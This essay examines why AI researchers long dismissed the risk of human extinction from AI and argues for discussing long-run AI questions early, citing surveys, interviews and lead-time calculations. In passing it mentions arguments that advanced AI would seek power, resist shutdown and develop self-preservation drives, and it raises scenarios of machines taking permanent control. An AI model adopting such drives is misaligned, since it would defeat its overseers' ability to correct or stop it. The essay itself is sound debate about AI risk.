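Marcus's question about how machines would kill everyone is reasonable, and vague answers to it deserve criticism. Defenders of the concern usually reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. That reply works only if the contest is like chess, where the stronger mind wins, and Marcus argues that wars are not like chess. He says less about machines that take permanent control without killing everyone.

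In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it is many technical breakthroughs away. He calls recursive self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s to avoid technical detail. But an idea's age is not evidence against it, and METR published a numerical estimate two months later. Newport could fairly answer that faster progress at one company is still a long way from superintelligence.

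Yet Newport also wants outsiders to intervene. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic take reckless risks because they believe they are racing toward superintelligence, and he points to hacking attacks on the AI company Hugging Face that resulted from OpenAI's experiments that summer. He thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and that pursuing it is an urgent problem. These views are compatible because a company can do serious damage without reaching its goal.

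The philosopher Dan Williams concedes the most to the view he doubts, which he divides into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He accepts the direction, but expects self-improvement to be slower than enthusiasts think, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and social change to be more gradual. One of his reasons is that very large, very sudden changes are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. He adds that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, so governments and the public should allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

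Earlier skeptics also disputed the speed of change, but they concluded that the subject could wait. Ng gave remoteness as a reason not to work on the problem, and in 2018 Marcus still associated apocalyptic fears with science fiction. Williams's doubts lead to a different conclusion, because a slower change in the same direction raises most of the same questions and only allows more time to answer them. If machines take over most office work in 2056 instead of 2029, someone who starts an office job at 22 in 2026 will be 52 when it happens, with perhaps fifteen years left to work.

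## What besides argument has kept researchers from the question?

AI researchers could have made Williams's point about slow change in 1990, but few did. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) offers an explanation. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical, which have little to do with deep learning's flaws.

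The evidence for such explanations is uneven. Much of it consists of researchers' memories and their opinions of one another, and most of the people who collected it were themselves worried about AI.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI collapse after inflated promises fail. The first came in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for the body that funded British science, and support for AI research in Britain shrank. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.

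Krueger thinks such cycles changed what researchers were willing to ask. He writes that by 2012 most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as driving a car. Promising a thinking machine made a researcher sound like the people whose promises had ended the last boom. Researchers could get grants for more modest goals, such as reducing errors in speech recognition, and could meet those goals without forming an opinion about superintelligence.

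Researchers also learned a legitimate lesson from the AI winters, which was to distrust confident dates for general AI. This lesson is hard to tell apart from the habit of avoiding the topic out of embarrassment, but someone who has learned that nobody can date general AI should be unsure when it will come, and should not mind other people discussing it.

In an oral history interview recorded with Galanos in June 2024, Hinton gives an example of how firmly researchers can treat a question as settled. When he arrived at the University of Edinburgh in 1972 to work on neural networks, almost everyone there told him he was wasting his time, because Minsky and Papert had supposedly proved that such networks were useless. He kept promising his supervisor that he would give up if he had no results in six months, and then asking for six more. Researchers also believed for years that larger networks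 would get stuck in bad solutions, but Hinton says none of them tested this. He won this argument and is telling his own side of it, but Leech and colleagues give a similar account of the proof's influence.

### Science fiction and outsiders

Many people first came across the idea of dangerous machines in films, and critics have often invoked that association. Yampolskiy lists some of their names for the concern, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". When Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, he focused on the existential threat because people already recognized the other dangers, but many called this one science fiction.

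The label "science fiction" can discourage a researcher from raising the subject even if she has never heard a reply to the argument. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, points out in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that nuclear power and spaceflight were also science fiction before engineers built them. But time machines were science fiction too, and nobody has built one, so an idea's appearance in novels is very weak evidence about whether it will come true.

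Who gave the warnings also mattered. Turing, Wiener and Good had all worked on computing or its mathematics, but Krueger writes that when the concern resurfaced, it came from outside the AI research community, and researchers were too quick to call the outsiders ignorant. Ignoring outsiders is often sensible in a technical field, since most of them misunderstand the technology, but skill at building AI gives a person only limited authority on what AI would do to society or how to control it. Yampolskiy compares the AI researcher to an expert on cement, who does not necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go.

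### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

One professional body, the AAAI, did take up the question, and its records show several of these influences. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI told the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Ng, Etzioni and Dietterich among the members. All three later publicly criticized either the concern or the surveys that measured it.

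Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, described its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three subgroups considered the pace of AI and the possible loss of control over it. The subgroup observed that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes, and was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists", and directing attention to shorter-term problems.

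The chairs gave almost no reasons for the low odds, except that progress had been gradual and AI researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected technical research to clarify how likely one was. The subgroup was therefore proposing to reassure the public about a probability that researchers had barely begun to study.

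The panel responded differently to another hypothetical danger, malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period and then attack them in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack, but they recommended research on defenses "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The case for discussing general AI early rests on the same reasoning. The panel may have applied that reasoning to malware because it expected the malware sooner, or because computer security was already a respectable subject with its own methods and experts.

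The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but stressed that the biologists had urgently needed to respond to a fast-moving technology, while AI researchers did not. About five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps overhyped. By the time of the slides, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

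The panel discussed the public's fear mainly as something for experts to correct, though it did not reject the subject outright. It wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces a much longer inquiry back to the panel.

### Working with systems that fail

Bengio has said that until 2023 he thought human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication and understood the argument about losing control of AI, but he had not fully absorbed what it meant for his own career. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he continued with his own work.

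When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it performed. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to deep learning, and the improvement seemed to come mostly from more computation and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

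Bengio believes that self-image also played a part. Researchers want to think that their work does good, so they tend to dismiss the idea that it could be destructive, or to look for reassuring arguments. In an interview with TIME, he compared recognizing this danger to learning that you have been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry, which suggests that he changed his mind against his own wishes.

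Hinton reversed his position the same spring for a somewhat different reason. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Brown explains in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton came to think digital systems had a great advantage. Many copies of a model can run on different machines, and each can immediately share what it learns with the others. A person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long, painful teaching. Hinton's estimate of the time until general AI fell from as much as 50 years to between 5 and 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

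Better systems prompted both reversals, so social pressure was probably not all that had held these men back. But Russell's argument did not depend on when general AI would arrive, and Bengio still set it aside for as long as he thought general AI was remote. His daily work made that easy. The new chatbots also did not persuade LeCun, who had the same background and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He continued to call doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

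### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Krueger also says that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for existential risk. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this idea in a survey of 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

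| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to get AI to pursue what people intend | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as their own survival | 21% | 63% |
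| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Of Field's respondents, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and more had heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" it.

Field defined general AI as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. Forty-two percent of his respondents agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they had in mind catastrophes that do not require general AI.

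Respondents' answers tended to form two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off and that its dangers are overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

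Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to believe less strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for only about 5 percent (the correlation squared) of the variation in that belief.

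Much of even this correlation may come from a few people. The averages Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, such as 1.86 (13/7) and 3.57 (25/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship program that funded the survey. They know the terms and worry about AI because both are part of their job. The response rate was only about 10 percent.

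Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Forty-three percent of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for adjusting a model to reduce its average error on examples, which machine learning researchers do all the time. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer respondents knew that term well.

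Even a strong correlation would not show which causes which, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. Field therefore ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random: Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention general AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's passage should have raised concern noticeably more than the WIRED article. But only 87 people got past this stage, and five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

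A longer event did change people's answers, though not those of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks superintelligence would cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

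They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
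|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The result shows that an hour of discussion can raise newcomers' estimates, at least on the same evening.

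It gives less support to the idea that people dismiss the danger because they have not heard the arguments. Before the talk, people's familiarity was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterward, the more familiar people gave lower estimates. A skeptic could say this is because the arguments impress people most before they have heard the replies. The fall among the experts is very weak evidence for that, since it came from two people.

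Some of the best-informed people reject the concern because they do not think it would be bad for AI to replace humans. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Google's cofounder Larry Page, who called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". More information about the danger would not change this view, though nobody has shown that many researchers share it.

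### Careers, money and the workplace

Yampolskiy thinks AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, because their pay, reputation and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction. He compares the industry's reassurances to those of tobacco companies. He also reports that some senior researchers contacted him and a colleague after they wrote a paper on how someone could deliberately design a malevolent AI. The researchers were concerned about the paper's effect on the development and funding of AI research.

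Hinton's case is better evidence that employers influence what researchers say than that they influence what researchers believe. He told an interviewer that he wanted to talk about safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as adding, "As long as I’m paid by Google, I can’t do that." *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an interview from before he left, in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios and praised Google for being careful. But he gives a technical reason for changing his mind, and he said in 2024 that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to speak out.

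Interviews from 2025 suggest that researchers at AI companies are not the most dismissive, which counts against money as the main cause. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier labs and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

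Twenty out of 25 is a poor guide to the whole field, because the team invited many of its 182 candidates for their publications on self-improving AI and found others through a program that trains AI safety researchers. The interviewees' comments about their workplaces are more useful.

Everyone at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and some said that their leaders encouraged them. By contrast, one PhD student said that anyone who raised such themes at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that in academia, "if you’re not criticizing, it means that you don’t know enough." A researcher at a frontier lab thought that academics avoided the topic for fear of losing funding, but this was an impression from outside academia.

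Bengio mentions another reason careful scientists might hold back. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to treat what Fermi considered a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction. By Szilard's account, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and preparing for it. Fermi's kind of caution protects scientists from making claims that turn out false, but it does not help anyone prepare for an unlikely disaster.

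Lab researchers also mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One former lab employee explained that people inside the labs had watched the systems improve and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. But several participants said believers tend to leave universities for the labs, and skeptics pointed out that the labs have investors to impress. A lab researcher's confidence could therefore come from better evidence, self-selection or the employer's interests, and interviews cannot separate these.

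The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people closest to a technology can be less certain about it than people one step removed. One of his cases was the guidance of nuclear missiles. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions the figures rested on. People one step removed, who relied on the missiles but had not produced the figures, were more certain. Uncertainty was highest among people far from the program or opposed to it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the people in the middle form a dip, which gives the "certainty trough" its name.

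Where AI researchers would fall on such a graph depends on the question. An academic who uses language models but has never trained a large one may be too sure that they are only tools, because he or she is a step removed from the work. A lab executive who relies on other people's safety tests may be too sure that the tests are adequate, for the same reason. The lab researchers in the interviews don't fit the pattern neatly, since they were close to the technology and more confident than academics about where it was heading. But expecting AI to become more capable is different from trusting it to do what its designers want, and MacKenzie's specialists doubted something closer to the latter.

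### Explaining the worriers

Critics also explain the concern by motives rather than arguments. One suggested motive is commercial, since a company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. "Doomsaying is great marketing," as an article in Undark puts it. This may help explain why some executives talk about extinction, but Turing and Wiener had no AI product to sell, and Hinton gave up a job at a company that did.

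Another explanation is ideological. Some critics trace the concern to longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. The historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have, unlike the actual agonies of the present. Other critics suspect that people raise the concern to distract from harms AI already causes.

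It is fair to ask about funding on both sides. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy technology investor who worries about AI, cofounded some of the best-known centers that study its risks, and people who work at such places would lose their purpose if the danger proved imaginary. Much of the evidence about skeptics' motives also has ties to groups concerned with AI risk. Programs for AI safety researchers paid for both Field's survey and the interviews, and Soares runs an organization devoted to the danger he was speaking about.

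In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the methods of machine learning. This is weak evidence that people fear AI because they do not know how it works, about as weak as the evidence that skeptics have not read enough about safety. Yampolskiy cites the suggestion that people resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of worth, much as Turing said of intellectuals in 1950. But people can also gain a sense of worth from believing that they are helping to save humanity. Bengio says that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people with strong views on either side to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

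None of these explanations can settle whether general AI is near or dangerous. A researcher's motives matter only if we have to take their word for a claim. We can check Marcus's experiment with even numbers and Russell's argument about control for ourselves, so neither is weaker if the AI winters made Marcus cautious or worried donors pay for Russell's research. The AAAI panel's reassurance is more vulnerable to doubts about motive, because its chairs offered little support for it beyond the opinion of eminent scientists. A lab researcher who gives a probability of extinction without explaining the reasoning is asking for the same kind of trust.

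## Why discuss long-run questions before they are urgent?

The case for early discussion rests on reasoning about dates and delays, which readers can check for themselves, and not on anyone's reputation. Its supporters have given six main reasons: answers take time to find, technologies become hard to change, there may be no clear warning, vested interests become entrenched, people make bad decisions in a hurry, and some work is far more valuable if done early.

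### Aliens, an asteroid and lead time

In a 2014 article in The Independent, Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists imagined a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They doubted that people would reply, "OK, call us when you get here", but thought this was more or less how people were treating AI. Russell later turned the story into an exchange of emails. In the version in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

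Russell made the same point with the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one that was going to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. Whether it is too soon depends on when the problem will arrive and how long people need to prepare and carry out a solution. Russell guessed that superintelligence was about 80 years away, which he called a more conservative estimate than the typical AI researcher's.

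The reasoning fits in one line. Let s be the number of years before work on a question begins, L its lead time, and T the number of years until general AI arrives. The answer is ready in time only if:

T ≥ s + L

If a treaty takes 15 years to negotiate and put into force, and talks begin in five years, the treaty helps only if general AI is at least 20 years away.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to comparing AI to an asteroid. He argued that an asteroid has a known path and date, whereas the warning about AI is that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some point. He compared this to a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when nobody could have done much about them. He thinks the best response to such warnings is usually to collect general resources and wait until people know more.

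Hanson is right that the asteroid analogy makes the problem look better defined than it is. But his comparison with worrying about nuclear bombs in 1500 is weak, because no government was paying anyone to build a bomb then, whereas people are now paid to work on general AI. Hanson also expects people to know a lot more a decade before general AI arrives, but this will help them only if they recognize that the last decade has begun.

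### The chance of being too late

Nobody knows when general AI will arrive, so deciding when to start means comparing the chances of being unready. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving within 10 years and a 45 percent chance of arriving within 20, and that some question has a lead time of 10 years. If people start now, they will be unready only if general AI arrives in the first 10 years, a 25 percent chance. If they wait 10 years to start, they will finish in year 20, and the chance of being unready rises by 20 percentage points to 45 percent.

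Early work may turn out to be useless, though. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of being usable, and if it fails, people begin again in year 10. The chance of being unready is then the average of 25 and 45 percent, or 35 percent, so starting now reduces it by 10 points instead of 20.

That calculation assumes that people notice the failure and begin again. If they trusted the early work and never replaced it, they would be unready whenever it was useless, and the total chance of being unready would be 62.5 percent, which is worse than waiting. People who start early therefore have to keep checking whether their work still fits the machines engineers are building.

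More generally, let F(t) be the chance that general AI arrives within t years, u the chance that early work is usable, and w the number of years someone proposes to wait. The gain from starting now is:

u × [F(w + L) − F(L)]

The part in brackets is the chance that general AI arrives after the early starters have finished but before the late starters have. This has a surprising consequence, which appears when people with different (and again invented) forecasts consider the same ten-year question:

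| Forecast | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Gain if early work is usable | Gain if it has half a chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably distant | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Uncertain | 25% | 45% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Probably imminent | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 5 points |

People who think general AI is probably distant gain almost as much from an early start as people who think it is almost here. If it is almost here, a ten-year project will probably finish too late even if it begins today, so it makes more sense to look for answers that take less time. The argument for starting early therefore doesn't require a belief that general AI is near, but it does require a real chance that general AI will arrive after a project started now would finish and before one started ten years from now would. Someone who is certain that general AI is more than 20 years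 away has no reason to start a ten-year project today, though they could still have reason to start a thirty-year one.

Whether to start early also depends on what must be given up to do so. Starting early makes sense if the increase in the probability of being ready, multiplied by the value of being ready, exceeds the value of what is given up. If the increase is 20 percentage points, being ready must be worth more than five times what is given up, and if it is 4 points, more than 25 times. The work of the hundred or so thinkers Chalmers wanted would easily meet this condition if it might prevent even a moderate disaster. A ban on new AI models might not, because it could delay medicines and other benefits that people want now. So the argument on its own justifies discussion and research much more readily than stopping anything.

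Forecasts of advanced AI can spread the probability over many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could transform the world, but his 80 percent range runs from three years away to a hundred. He also calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28 percent chance of AI that matches top experts arriving during the current U.S. presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore the 65 percent chance that this AI arrives in a different one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates forward, but a politician using any similarly wide forecast could make the same mistake.

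Ord warns politicians not to treat uncertainty about when general AI will arrive as a reason to believe whichever date they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that general AI could easily be more than a decade away. He still wants governments, academics and civil society to do more in case it comes early.

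### Easy to change or easy to understand

Hanson's complaint that we know too little and Russell's that we may act too late are the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma, a problem in controlling new technology that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

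Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could still have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted what exhaust from millions of cars would do to city air. By the time people could see the pollution, they had built suburbs, jobs and daily habits around driving.

The dilemma only partly supports the case for early discussion. It gives a reason not to wait for full knowledge, but it also implies that many early answers will be wrong. According to a summary of *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), Collingridge concluded from this that people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping their decisions reversible and easy to correct.

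Early discussion of general AI can help people identify choices that would be hard to undo, so that they can postpone them or make them easier to reverse. This is a more modest task than forecasting the future. For example, a city that hands its benefits office over to an AI system could keep enough trained staff to take the work back, even if it did not know in advance how the system might fail.

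### Will an alarm sound?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that there will be no moment when general AI is visibly close. If that is right, people who accept the arguments above can't rely on such a moment to tell them when to begin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI safety since long before deep learning's success, took his title from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks everybody tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everybody sees calm faces. He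 thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and that it works mainly by making it socially safe to leave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", expects people to always be able to dispute the signs that general AI is near. Even the people who achieve a breakthrough can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction only a 10 percent chance in 1939, and he ran the first one himself in 1942. People outside the leading project usually know even less. A researcher who judges the distance by how hard the work feels will always think general AI is far off, because labs pay researchers to work on whatever is still hard.

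Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no system would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 percent, and within a few months it reached about 70.

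He concluded that most confident estimates of the distance to general AI aren't based on any model of how the field will progress. The panel's silence suggests this but doesn't prove it, because someone can be unable to predict near-term progress and still know that general AI is far off. The story most weakens the claim that people will recognize the warning signs, since the panel could hardly name any.

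Yudkowsky concluded that people must either act while they are uncertain or not act. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, he wrote that those who wait will, at best, not act "until it’s too late to help much".

Katja Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts surveys, agreed with about half of the essay but thought the comparison with fire alarms was wrong, because real alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even while an alarm was ringing. She also doubted that fear of looking frightened was the whole explanation, because people dislike standing out in any way and find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation in front of the class.

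In her view, people normally respond to danger without one decisive signal. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Group pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it, so she suggested ways to speed it up. People can say in advance what event would change their behavior. Researchers can provide evidence for others to cite, such as surveys. An organization can also give someone the authority to halt a project and let that person set the rules "in coolness ahead of time".

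Events since then have partly supported both. Opinion has changed, though Yudkowsky had expected it to stay frozen until very near the end. The reversals by Bengio and Hinton, and the later warning from employees of AI companies, look like the gradual process Grace described. But no event has persuaded everyone, and LeCun remains unconvinced. Gradual change may be fast enough if the problem takes two years to solve, but much too slow if it takes fifteen.

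### Interests and closing windows

While some people wait for clearer signs, others acquire reasons to resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the Collingridge dilemma, explains that groups with a stake in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct attempts to control it. OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors now have far more to lose from a strict new rule than they did before customers paid for their models.

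*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes agreements that rivals might accept only while nobody knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Each country should value a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting power and wealth more than a 20 percent chance of all of it, so both have a reason to promise now that the winner will share. The winner no longer has that reason after the race. Similarly, almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to seize the government, but people already in a position to do so would be harder to persuade.

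Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a winner with no reason to sign it would have no reason to keep it either. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the commitment credible would be very hard. An early agreement would probably need practical measures as well as a written promise. They propose, for instance, spreading data centers and the makers of essential chip components across several democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all.

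Some forms of influence are also temporary. AI researchers can now pressure companies by refusing to work for those that cross certain lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union to do this. Researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

Early rules can also last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries may settle new rules around 2027, before anyone knows what AI will make possible there. This is a reason to discuss early rules carefully, but not always to adopt them quickly, since a bad rule can last just as long.

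### Deciding in a hurry

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if the participants had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him because they expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Procedures would fall behind too. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its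 trial results, possibly in part because they must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

This matters less if change is slower than that, and Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons to think it may be. If AI spreads over several decades, as electricity did, legislatures will have time for more than one attempt. But only people who are confident that change will be slow can count on that time. Ord points out that people who wait for certainty will probably get it only once events are already happening, when little will be possible except "knee-jerk responses".

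A committee that meets before a crisis may lack the facts and the attention from busy people that a crisis would bring. It may be too soon to draft a final law, but officials can work out several options, learn the background and agree on what would make them act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. Companies might dispute whether they had reached it, but agreeing on a threshold early leaves less to argue about in an emergency.

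### What to do early and what to leave

These reasons do not apply equally to every kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of effort does the most good. He first gave a reason to wait, which is that people have trouble seeing far ahead. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may study the wrong danger, or the wrong part of it, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools.

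But Ord also described several kinds of work that benefit from an early start. Changing direction sooner means less effort is wasted on the wrong course. Skills and good organization are useful for longer if they are developed early. Recruiting brings in people who do more work later, and Ord thought that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work. Finally, some research has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people cannot speed it up much.

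Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He had no measurements to support these figures. He was least certain about the need to do some work in sequence, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. So anyone who claims that technical research needs a very long lead time should explain why more researchers could not shorten it.

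Ord made an exception for some specific research that has to come early, because it shows whether a danger is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract more people. When he wrote, he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away. By his own median estimate of 2038, at least half of that wait is over, so his argument now favors much more direct work than it did then.

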